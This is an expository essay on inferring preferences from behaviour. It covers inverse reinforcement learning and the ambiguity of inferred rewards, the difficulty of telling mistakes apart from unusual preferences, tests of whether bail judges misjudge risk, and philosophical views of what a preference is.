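An expert who knows how the machine will interpret her answers may also have a reason to classify some cases differently than she would in practice. For example, if the machine estimates the median of her varying thresholds but she considers another threshold correct, she can change her answers to move the estimate to that threshold. Because she chose those answers to influence the machine, an observer who took them for ordinary decisions would misread them.

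Robertson and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts on synthetic data and on 569 breast cancer cases with 30 measurements each. In the cancer experiment, the experts used a random subset of the measurements. The table compares the method's average error in estimating the threshold with that of a method that doesn't choose the cases it learns from.

| Cases the expert classified | Expert uses 15 measurements | Expert uses 25 | Expert uses all 30 |
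|---|---|---|---|
| 15, not chosen | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.194 |
| 15, chosen | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
| 30, not chosen | 0.174 | 0.157 | 0.195 |
| 30, chosen | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.047 |

Choosing the cases reduced the error by more than half in every comparison. The researchers measured the error against the threshold that ordinary inverse decision theory gave when it used the whole training set, and no human experts took part. The experiment therefore shows that well-chosen cases can lead to much the same answer with far less data, but it is weaker evidence that this answer matches what an expert wants.

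Choosing the cases doesn't remove the need to know what the expert believes. Dr Cole would answer the six questions the same way as Dr Ames. She would judge the patient at 9.375 per cent to be at 18.75 per cent, just below her threshold of 20, and the patient at 10.9375 per cent to be at almost 22. The machine would make the same estimate for both doctors, and for Dr Cole it would be wrong by a factor of two.

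## What changes when one choice affects later ones?

The emergency room doctor's decision about one patient didn't affect which patient she saw next, but many choices do affect what comes later. Someone who takes an unpaid internship may enjoy the work, or she may dislike it and want the job it leads to. An observer who sees only that she took it can't tell which.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what an agent values from a sequence of choices in which earlier ones affect later ones. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three early algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists were already studying the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that their mathematics is very similar.

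### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. The reward function gives a number for each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much weight she gives to later rewards. She chooses her actions to make the expected value of this total as high as possible:

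first reward + γ·(second reward) + γ²·(third reward) + …

A policy specifies what she does in each state. We can suppose that the observer knows the states, the actions, the discount factor and where each action leads, and has watched long enough to know her policy, so only the reward function is unknown.

Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, because every action is then as good as any other. No behaviour can refute this reward, just as nothing Bob chose could refute complete indifference, though The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly. Even if the observer excludes it, a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for everything else also fits any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Ng and Russell picked a reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible.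 This gives the observer a single answer, but the agent's own reward may not be the one that maximises that margin.

### Moving reward from one step to another

Some changes to the rewards never alter the best course of action. Choose any number Φ for each state, known as its potential, and add this to the reward for each step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, her discounted total changes by

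[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a last term that shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Since every plan starts from s₀, the total for each plan changes by the same amount, and the best plan is still the best.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can go to A or B from either one. She gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B, and her γ is 0.5. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

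| Step | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| moves from A to B | 1 | 5 − 0 | 6 |
| stays in B | 1 | 5 − 10 | −4 |
| moves from B to A | 0 | 0 − 10 | −10 |

With the original reward, an agent in A does best to move to B and stay there, for a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. With the new reward, moving to B gives 6 and staying there gives −4 a step, so the total is still 6 − 4·(1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2. If the agent starts in B, every plan is worth 10 less than under the original reward. Staying is worth −8 and leaving for good is worth −10, so the agent stays.

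An observer who inferred the new reward might conclude that she hates being in B and stays only because of the penalty for leaving, while one who inferred the original reward would conclude that she likes it there. Both rewards predict the same behaviour, so the inferred reward for a step may not show whether the agent values that step.

In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding potentials in this way, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, preserves the best policy in every environment. Any other change can alter the best policy in some environment. Within a single environment, even more changes preserve it. For example, lowering the reward for an action the agent already avoids does not change what she does.

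### What randomising reveals

An agent who always takes the best action shows only which action is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent who randomises, taking better actions more often. Her choices follow the formula that Jern and colleagues used for bags of candy, with Q(s, a)/λ in place of a bag's utility. Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s, is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. A larger λ makes her choices more random.

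Machine learning researchers usually derive it by assuming that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. The economist John Rust derived it by assuming that the agent always does what is best for her, but has passing reasons that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that the two accounts imply the same probabilities if the hidden reasons follow a particular distribution.

If λ is 1, the agent with the original reward goes to B on 73.1 per cent of steps, whichever state she is in. With a reward of zero she would do so on 50 per cent, so the observer can reject that reward. But with the new reward she would also go to B on 73.1 per cent of steps. The observer can infer from this frequency that going to B is worth 1 more to her in the long run than going to A, but not how much of that comes immediately. Under the new reward, going to B gives her 6 more immediately, but being in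 B is then worth 10 less than being in A, or 5 less after discounting.

Cao and colleagues prove that this happens in general. The observer can choose any value for being in each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the agent's behaviour. The two-state example has four rewards to infer but only two independent frequencies, one for each state, so two numbers remain free. One raises or lowers all the rewards equally, which never affects a choice. The other is the difference between Φ(B) and Φ(A). According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions, and notes that rewards for events that never occur are also free.

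### Watching a more patient agent

Observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor can reveal the difference between Φ(B) and Φ(A). Suppose her γ is 0.9. If the original reward is correct, being in B is no better than being in A, because she can go to B from either. Her discount factor then doesn't affect her choices, and she goes to B on 73.1 per cent of steps, as the first agent does. If the new reward is correct, being in B is worse by 10, which after discounting lowers the value of going there by 9, instead of 5 for the first agent. Going to B is then worth 6 − 9 = −3 compared with going to A, so she does it on fewer than 5 per cent of steps.

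More generally, if D is Φ(B) − Φ(A), going to B is worth 1 − 0.4·D more to the second agent than going to A. She goes to B on 73.1 per cent of steps, so D must be 0, and the observer therefore knows the reward function except for a constant added to every step.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same rewards is enough if their discount factors or environments differ in a suitable way. A change of environment helps because it alters what an action leads to without changing its immediate reward. For instance, if the move from A to B began to fail half the time, the agent would face the consequences of being in B less often, and her response would show how much those consequences matter to her.

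The two situations must also differ enough. If, by chance, the second agent goes to B on 75 per cent of steps in a small sample, the observer's estimate of D is off by about a quarter. If the second agent's γ were 0.51 instead of 0.9, the same sampling error would put the estimate off by almost 10, as large as the change that turned the original reward into the new one.

A known last step can help too, because nothing comes after it. On her last step, an agent with the original reward has a 73.1 per cent chance of going to B, while an agent with the new reward has a 99.8 per cent chance. Cao and colleagues show that, with a fixed end date, an observer can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward function doesn't change over time, the observer knows what ending in each state is worth, and the agent's actions can lead to enough different sequences of states. *Efficient Reward Identification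 In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that change only occasionally.

Another approach is to assume that the reward depends only on the agent's state, not on what she does there. This often identifies the reward up to a constant, but not if she can't control some feature of her situation. Suppose day and night shifts alternate whatever she does, and her γ is 0.5. Adding 1 to the reward for every day shift and subtracting 2 from the reward for every night shift changes the value of all the plans she can choose between by the same amount. We can't infer from her choices whether she prefers day shifts, because she never chooses between day and night.

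### What economists assume instead

Economists knew about this ambiguity before machine learning researchers did. Rawat and Rust trace it to work by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Cao and colleagues say Magnac and Thesmar's result is similar to their own but uses a different account of why agents randomise.

Economists usually solve this problem by assuming the reward for one action in each state. The observed choice frequencies then determine the other rewards. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a reader who quits gets a reward of zero from then on. This lets them separate how much readers enjoy an episode from how much they want to find out what happens next.

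Such an assumption can be wrong even if the inferred reward fits the agent's behaviour. In the two-state example, an observer who correctly assumed that going to A always gives zero reward would recover the original reward. An observer who instead assumed that staying put always gives zero reward would infer a reward of 2 for moving to B and −2 for moving back, as if the agent liked arriving in B but didn't care about being there. This reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly when γ is 0.5. But it predicts that an agent with a γ of 0.9 would go to B on 55 per cent of steps, when the true figure is 73.1 per cent.

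*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that errors of this kind can even reverse the sign of a predicted effect. But some predictions are safe. If a toll makes every step into B worth 0.5 less to the agent, every reward that fitted her old behaviour implies that she will now go there on 62 per cent of steps. The toll lowers all these rewards by the same amount on the same steps, so they still differ only by potentials.

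Looking for a simple reward wouldn't expose the mistaken assumption either. Suppose the observer prefers reward functions with as many zeros as possible. In the two-state example, six reward functions with two zeros each fit the behaviour, and none with three zeros does. The six include the original reward and the one that gives 2 for arriving in B.

So far the observer has known the discount factor. Magnac and Thesmar showed that an observer can't separate it from the rewards using choices alone, as *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts. An agent with the original reward goes to B on 73.1 per cent of steps whether she is very patient or cares only about the present. To measure her patience, the observer needs something that changes her future without changing what she gets now. If a shop announces that prices will rise next month and she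 stocks up today, she must care about next month. But the observer must assume that the announcement didn't also make shopping today more enjoyable. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) studies such assumptions, and the 2025 paper uses restrictions on the shape of the rewards.

### Which ambiguities matter in a new environment?

Whether an observer needs to resolve the ambiguity depends on how they will use the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue that the ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidates lead to the same answer to the observer's question. For example, an observer could use any reward that fits the two-state agent's choices to find the best policy in the agent's current environment.

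Economists often want to predict what people will do after something changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little in the past to learn much from its changes, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax and used those preferences to predict the effects of a lower one.

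Suppose the move from A to B starts to fail half the time, leaving the agent in A. An observer who has recorded a reward of 6 for *trying* to move will predict that she leaves B whenever she gets there, so that she can get the reward for trying again. Under that reward, for an agent who always takes the best action, leaving B each time is worth −7.2 and staying is worth −8. Under the original reward, she would stay in B.

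The observer could avoid this error by recording a reward of 6 for *arriving* in B. The potentials would then still cancel in the new environment. But none of the agent's attempts to move failed in the old environment, so her behaviour there is consistent with any reward for failing. She should keep trying to reach B if that reward is 0, but stay in A if it is −100.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward for an action can depend on the state it leads to, behaviour in one environment reveals at most the action's average reward across the states it can lead to there. If the probabilities of those states are different in a new environment, the action's average reward there could be anything. Cao and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the current state and the action. That assumption may hold for someone who enjoys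 the exercise of walking to B, but it fails for someone who walks there to catch a train, because their reward depends on getting there.

An agent's choices reveal more about its preferences in some environments than in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first. An observer who can choose where to watch an agent should therefore look for environments where the agent's actions have varied consequences.

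Asking her to compare short sequences of steps can reveal more than watching her. Skalse and colleagues show that if she makes random errors of the kind described above, an unlimited number of these comparisons determines her reward for every step possible in her environment. Suppose she compares staying in B for one step with taking no step at all. She would usually choose the step under the original reward and no step under the new one. She never faces that choice in her ordinary behaviour, because every step she takes leads to another.

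## Can mistakes be told apart from unusual preferences?

So far, the observer has usually known how the agent decides, or at least what kinds of mistakes she makes. The doctor who read only two measurements was easy to interpret if the observer knew which two. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, and an observer who doesn't expect it will interpret it as a preference.

Suppose Nora walks past a bakery every morning on her way to a café that sells fruit salad, and every morning she stops and buys a pastry. She may like pastries best, or she may prefer the salad and give in to the smell. An observer who starts out thinking these equally likely might assume that she chooses her favourite nine times in ten and slips at random otherwise. Each pastry then multiplies the odds that she prefers pastries by nine, and after five mornings they are 59,049 to 1. If she actually prefers the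 salad, more mornings like these will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about someone like Nora without assuming anything about how rational she is. They explain her behaviour by a reward function and a decision rule, which they call a planner, that turns the reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce her actual policy.

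They then suppose that the observer knows Nora's whole policy, including what she would do if pastries cost 20 euros or if someone paid her to walk past. At least three odd pairs still fit it.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else |
| takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Nora does, 0 for anything else |
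| follows Nora's policy whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |

Her choices could mean that she maximises and always gets what she wants, that she minimises and always gets what she wants least, or that she ignores rewards and wants nothing in particular. A more believable explanation, that she values the salad more but the smell weakens her resolve, fits her choices no better than these.

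Every possible reward function fits Nora's behaviour, because we can combine any of them with the planner that follows her policy whatever the reward function is. Mindermann and Armstrong call this proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Watching Nora in a different environment wouldn't help, because the policy already includes what she would do there, and all the pairs that fit it make the same predictions. This differs from the previous section, where an observer who couldn't identify an optimal agent's rewards could often make progress that way. If Nora stopped going to the bakery when it raised its prices, for example, both a maximiser of her rewards and a minimiser of their negatives would stop too.

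An observer can use Bayes' rule only after giving each planner a prior probability. Suppose Nora is equally likely to prefer pastry or salad, and she either always takes the one she prefers or always takes the other. If the observer is 99 per cent sure that she takes the one she prefers, seeing her take a pastry raises the probability that she prefers pastry from 50 to 99 per cent. If the observer thinks the two planners are equally likely, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Seeing her take more pastries changes neither result.

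This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on Nora's behalf. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest loss that any course of action could cause. Nora's behaviour rules out no reward function, so the helper can't be sure that this one isn't hers.

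### Does the simplest explanation win?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations when several fit the evidence. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Suppose the shortest program that generates a planner and reward function fitting Nora's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. We can extend this program to apply the planner to the reward function, which produces her policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and set all the rewards to zero. If these additions take 10 bits, the new pair has a complexity of at most 1,010 bits. Similar additions produce the other two pairs in the table, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits her behaviour.

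Suppose that in the correct pair, Nora values salad but gives in to temptation. We can similarly reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before doing anything else. In the new pair she dislikes salad but behaves exactly as before. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the two pairs differ in complexity by at most the same small constant, here 10 bits.

The proof requires a programming language that can express these additions briefly. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that any reasonable language can, because finding the largest of several numbers or changing a sign takes only a line or two of code. But researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, and someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program.

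Two pairs with similar complexity may still have quite different probabilities. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of 1,024 to 1. If "largest" is shorter than "smallest" in the observer's language, the prior will favour maximisers over minimisers. But this advantage comes from the choice of language, and Nora's behaviour can't strengthen or weaken it, so the observer would in effect be assuming that people try to get what they want.

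Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the odd ones, and they give informal arguments for this but no proof. One argument is that describing people's biases takes a great deal of information. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to reproduce such details.

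But Nora's policy already contains much of this information, so Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that deciding which parts of her behaviour are biases requires information that the policy doesn't contain. They cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their answers after hearing arguments. People have also thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate it from preferences.

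These arguments make the conjecture plausible, but the disagreements show only that people don't all use the same simple procedure. A simple procedure might still exist. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the correct explanation of Nora were the simplest of all, its reverse would be almost as simple.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* sketches a proof that the problem remains if the measure also counts the program's running time, at least when planners can read the code that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three odd pairs, but others could replace them. For example, Nora might ignore rewards on some days and get a reward for whatever she does on the other days.

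Mindermann and Armstrong allow that someone could know what Nora wants. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. The two researchers infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how rational humans are, which the researchers call normative assumptions. People could not have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

### Modelling a known bias

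An observer who knows which biases people tend to have can include planners with those biases in the list of possible planners. Mindermann and Armstrong report that Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 for agents who plan only a short way ahead or discount the future inconsistently. They used Bayesian inference to estimate the bias and the preferences together.

For example, suppose a pastry is worth 6 to Nora and a salad 10, and she divides the value of any food by one plus the number of minutes she has to wait for it. The bakery is three minutes from her home, and the café is one minute past the bakery. When she leaves home, the pastry is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the salad 10/5 = 2, so she sets out for the café. At the bakery door, the pastry is worth 6 and the salad only 10/2 = 5, so she goes in.

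If the observer asks Nora to order the evening before, she will choose the salad, while someone who liked pastries more would order a pastry. Nora may also know her own weakness. Suppose a longer route avoids the bakery and reaches the café in five minutes. At home, she values a salad by that route at 10/6 = 1.67, which is more than she values the pastry she expects to buy on the short route, so she takes the detour. Someone who discounts at a constant rate would never do this, because she would take the short route and either stop for the pastry or walk past it to the salad.

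The detour is good evidence of inconsistent discounting only if the observer can rule out other reasons for it, such as a prettier street. It also doesn't show that buying the pastry is a mistake, because her tastes may change, so that she wants a salad at home and a pastry when she smells one at the bakery door. Both accounts predict the order, the detour and the pastry. An observer who says that she *really* wants the salad has decided that her preference at home counts for more than her preference at the door.

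### Choices that reveal a false belief

We can sometimes avoid this problem by making a strong assumption about what the agent wants. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) is about actions that people wouldn't take if they could fully assess the consequences. If we assume that someone wants only money, her choices can reveal such a mistake.

Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads four times in a row. The observer offers her either 10 euros if the next toss is tails or 12 euros if it is heads, and she bets on tails. Let the utility of getting nothing be zero. If p is her probability of tails, her choice implies

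p·u(10 euros) ≥ (1 − p)·u(12 euros)

Since she prefers 12 euros to 10, p must be more than 1/2. The observer doesn't need to know how much more she values the larger sum. The coin is fair, so her belief is false.

But if she values winnings more after tails, as Ruth did on rainy days, the same bet is no mistake.

If an agent wants only money, some combinations of bets reveal a mistake whatever she believes about the odds. Suppose she pays 6 euros for a ticket that pays 10 if a coin lands heads, and another 6 for a ticket that pays 10 if the same toss lands tails. She is certain to lose 2 euros. Someone who enjoys gambling, however, might knowingly buy both.

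Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that judging which situations make people better off always requires assumptions and data from outside their choices, even if people never err and the observer has unlimited data on what they choose. One example is the worker whose day and night shifts alternated whatever she did. With these additions, choices can help identify preferences, mistakes and well-being together. But if the observer measures her happiness with a survey or a brain scan, someone still has to decide whether the measurement captures what is good for her.

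### Ranking options without diagnosing mistakes

Governments often want to know which policies make people better off, even when people's choices are inconsistent. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* lists several ways economists have tried to find out, including classifying some choices as mistakes and relying on surveys of well-being. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that uses choices but doesn't require the observer to explain them. It counts x as better than y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available.

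We can apply this rule to the traveller who strikes out some resorts before comparing the rest. Suppose he ranks resort c above a and a above b, but strikes out c whenever b is on the list.

| On the list | He picks |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | a |
| a, b | a |
| a, c | c |
| b, c | b |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks a above b because the agent never picks b when a is available. It ranks neither a nor c above the other, because the agent chooses a over c from the full list but c over a when offered only those two. An economist who required a complete ordering would have to treat one of these choices as a mistake, but the rule leaves open whether either was a mistake.

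The rule also can't rank options in a circle if it takes account of the agent's choice from a menu of all the options in that circle. She has to choose something from that menu, but a circle would mean that she chooses nothing from it.

However, the rule ranks b above c because the traveller never picks c when b is available, even though he himself ranks c best of the three and b worst. The rule may be right if he strikes out c for a good reason, but if he does it from a bad habit, the rule treats that habit as evidence of what is good for him. Rubinstein and Salant describe a more extreme case, a man who consistently minimises his happiness. The rule would rank all his options in reverse.

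An observer could discard the choices that result from bad habits and apply the rule to the rest. This would produce a more useful ranking, but the observer would first have to decide which choices were mistakes.

### Do bail judges make mistakes?

In New York City, judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial are supposed to consider only the risk that he won't return to court. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether their decisions show that they misjudge this risk. We can describe a judge's preferences with the loss parameter c, as we did for doctors. She detains a defendant if she thinks his risk is above c, releases him if it is below c, and may do either if it equals c.

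A judge may learn things in the courtroom that aren't in the records, so releasing a defendant who looks risky on paper isn't necessarily a mistake. And nobody knows whether the defendants she detained would have returned to court if released. Rambachan deals with these missing outcomes by comparing judges who hear similar cases, since the courts assign cases to them more or less at random.

For example, suppose two judges see defendants of the same race and age with short criminal records. The strict judge detains 30 out of every 100, and 14 of the 70 she releases don't return to court. The lenient judge detains only 10 out of 100, and 18 of the 90 he releases don't return. Even if all 10 people he detained would also have failed to return, the total would be no more than 28 in 100. The strict judge released 14 of these, so at most 14 of the 30 people she detained, or 47 per cent, would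 have failed to return.

Now suppose she also releases some defendants with long records, and half of them don't return. If her predictions are accurate and her c is the same for both groups, c must be at least 0.5, because she released people with an average risk of 50 per cent. But c must also be at most 0.47, because she detained people with an average risk no higher than that, so no value of c fits. Information from the courtroom can't explain this either, because the averages include everyone in each group, whatever she knew about them.

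She might still have an unusual preference, such as being more reluctant to detain people with long records. If her c were 0.55 for them and 0.4 for people with short records, she could make these decisions without any mistake. Rambachan proves that if preferences may depend on every recorded characteristic, an observer can't identify mistakes, provided the detained defendants in each group might have been at least as risky as those released. He therefore assumes that certain characteristics can affect a judge's predictions but not her c.

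The data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, and the main sample contains about 569,000 cases. Rambachan tests the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. Dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would leave about four cases in each group, so he instead uses machine learning to predict defendants' risk from the outcomes of people whom other judges released. He then compares ten levels of predicted risk.

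| What may affect a judge's c | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| no characteristics | 48% | 24% |
| race | 48% | 24% |
| race and age | 48% | 20% |
| race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction allows for the possibility that some of the 25 judges fail by chance. The lowest corrected figure, 20 per cent, means five judges. The share is higher when c may depend on race and the type of charge than when c must be constant, even though this gives the judges more freedom. This is probably because each version of the test groups the defendants differently, which affects how easily it detects mistakes.

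The judges who failed didn't distinguish enough between defendants at low and high risk. Their clearest inconsistencies involved the two lowest and two highest levels of predicted risk, and the researchers found none when they tested only the levels in between. Rambachan and Ludwig's *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024) also estimates the share of a judge's decisions that would have to be set aside before some permitted preference could fit the rest. For the median judge who failed before the correction, this share was 31 per cent when c could depend on race and age.

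The results depend on what the judges were trying to predict. If a judge is supposed to prevent both missed court dates and new arrests, and gives them equal weight, at least 64 per cent of the 25 judges fail. If she may weight missed court dates, violent crimes and other crimes differently, the figure falls to 20 per cent.

Rambachan and Ludwig say that they test two things together: whether the judges' predictions are accurate and whether the assumption about their preferences holds. A judge might fail the test because she cares about something that the assumption excludes. For example, she might be reluctant to detain married defendants. If marriage isn't in the records, and married defendants are less likely to return to court, her sympathy for them could look like a failure to recognise their risk.

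Rambachan suggests three ways to choose the assumption. Researchers can follow earlier studies, exclude characteristics that shouldn't matter under the law or social norms, or try several assumptions and see whether the result changes. Trying several shows how unusual a judge's preferences would have to be to explain her decisions. Basing the assumption on the law changes the question slightly, because a judge who fails the test may have done exactly what she wanted for reasons the law doesn't allow.

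### How many people are making a mistake?

The New York data identify each judge, but in other cases an observer may know only how many people in a population chose each option. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study when such an observer can work out how common each type of person is. They assume the observer knows which options each type might choose, but not how often it chooses them.

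Suppose an insurer offers two new plans with the same cover, one cheap and one expensive, and also lets customers keep last year's plan. Careful customers always take the cheap plan, careless ones take either new plan without comparing prices, and passive ones always keep the old plan. Kops and colleagues prove that the share of each type is identifiable, for almost any frequencies with which each type takes its possible options, if and only if each type can be matched with a different option that it might take. This condition holds here because careful customers can be matched with the cheap plan, careless ones with the expensive plan and passive ones with the old plan.

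If 50 per cent of customers take the cheap plan, 20 per cent take the expensive one and 30 per cent keep the old one, then 30 per cent are passive. If careless customers take the expensive plan half the time, 40 per cent of customers are careless and 30 per cent are careful. If careless customers take it 80 per cent of the time, 25 per cent are careless and 45 per cent are careful.

Following the same customers for a second year could settle this. Suppose each careless customer chooses afresh each year, and 10 per cent of all customers take the expensive plan both years. Since 20 per cent took it in the first year, half of them took it again. Careless customers therefore take it half the time, so they make up 40 per cent of all customers. Kops and colleagues give general conditions under which repeated choices reveal both the mix of types and how each type chooses.

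But suppose some customers always take whichever plan is listed first, and that happens to be the cheap one. Careful customers always choose that plan too, so we could never tell from their choices how many people compared prices and how many were lucky.

Kops and colleagues' theorem applies whatever we call the types. An observer who calls some customers "careless" assumes that nobody has a good reason to pay more for the same cover. If these customers trust the expensive plan's brand or like its colour, the observer would no longer call their choices mistakes, but the table of possible choices and the estimated shares would stay the same.

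### What can a test of error show?

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, distinguish between what an observer assumes in order to interpret behaviour and what the observer learns from it. For example, the same bets can teach us that someone misjudges a coin, if we assume she wants only money, or that she likes betting on tails, if we assume she knows the coin is fair. Her bets don't show which assumption to make.

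Still, observers can test many assumptions about error. If Nora orders a pastry the evening before, she isn't someone who values salad more but discounts the future inconsistently. An observer can toss the coin many times to check that it is fair, or ask customers whether they knew the price of each plan. The observer can also tell customers the prices. Anyone who then switches to the cheap plan probably hadn't known or noticed them. If customers keep the expensive plan, it is less likely that they were mistaken about the price.

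No such test can show that Nora should follow the preference she has at home, or that a customer shouldn't pay extra for a colour. These are judgements about what the agent ought to have done. An observer may have good grounds for them, including what the agent says on reflection, but has to decide how much weight those reflections deserve. For judges, the law provides a standard, which is that only the risk of a defendant failing to return should count. A judge who knows how risky married defendants are and releases them out of sympathy is not following this rule, even if her predictions are perfect and her decisions are what she wants.

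## If several preference orderings fit all the behaviour, is one of them correct?

Nora chooses a pastry every day. This fits a preference for pastries, but it also fits a preference for fruit salad that she doesn't act on once she reaches the bakery. If an observer can't tell which is correct, there may be a fact about her preference that the evidence doesn't settle, or there may be no such fact. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first case underdetermination and the second indeterminacy.

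Their example of something most economists consider indeterminate is the scale of a utility function, since hardly anyone thinks that someone's real utilities are 3, 2 and 1 rather than 6, 4 and 2. Nora's preferences are harder to treat as indeterminate, because a friend deciding whether to suggest a route that avoids the bakery would like to know what she really wants.

For a more extreme case, suppose Nora does like pastries best and always takes what she likes best. Aron ranks every option in the opposite order and always takes the one he ranks lowest. He also buys a pastry every morning, and the theorem about planners and rewards implies that he and Nora would make the same choice from any menu. Whether Aron is really different from Nora, or is just Nora described perversely, depends on what a preference is.

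### Preferences as patterns of choice

In the tradition that began with Samuelson's early work, preferring a pastry to a salad means that you choose the pastry, or would choose it, when both are on offer. Aron would choose the pastry, so he prefers it. On this view, nobody can want the opposite of what they consistently choose, so the puzzle does not arise.

Holding this view doesn't require denying that people have minds. Thoma (2021) defends it in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* as a way to stay neutral about what causes choices. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after careful calculation, and researchers have applied the same models to rats and pigeons. If an agent's choices are consistent, a model can describe them without describing how the agent makes them.

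Thoma's main argument is about how finely we describe the options. Wanting coffee might explain why someone drank from a mug, but she doesn't always take coffee when she can. A consistent ranking therefore has to distinguish, for example, coffee when she is late from coffee when there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate mental attitude to every such outcome, even when they choose deliberately and for good reasons. She therefore treats the ranking as a summary of choices. This summary can help us work out the broader desires behind them, such as wanting coffee or wanting to be considerate.

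This is a good argument about the word "preference" in decision theory, but it leaves the friend's question open. Nora and Aron have the same preferences in Thoma's sense, and we can still ask whether they have the same desires.

If preferences are patterns of choice, the best further evidence is choices from more menus. What Nora says and what happens in her brain matter only as clues to what she would choose. One objection to this view is that we can't describe anyone as consistently choosing against their preferences. Rubinstein and Salant's man who always minimises his own happiness would count as preferring misery. The view also doesn't easily explain preferences over outcomes that nobody gets to choose. A voter may prefer one candidate to another, but she chooses only how to vote. We have to ask whom she would choose if she could pick the winner, and the answer depends on something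 about her that isn't a choice.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, considers two further objections. One is that a preference can't explain a choice if it only describes that choice. The other is that a science should identify causes. Vredenburgh replies that both rely on the wrong view of explanation, and that revealed preference theorists should adopt a unificationist one. Roughly, on that view, a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under one pattern. This may satisfy someone who wants to predict Nora's purchases, but her friend won't learn from it whether Nora would be glad to have avoided the bakery.

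### Preferences as causes of choice

Many philosophers think preferences are mental states that, together with beliefs, cause choices. Hausman takes a preference to be a comparison of two options that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant. Sen argued in 1973 that economists were too pessimistic about using introspection and conversation to learn what people prefer.

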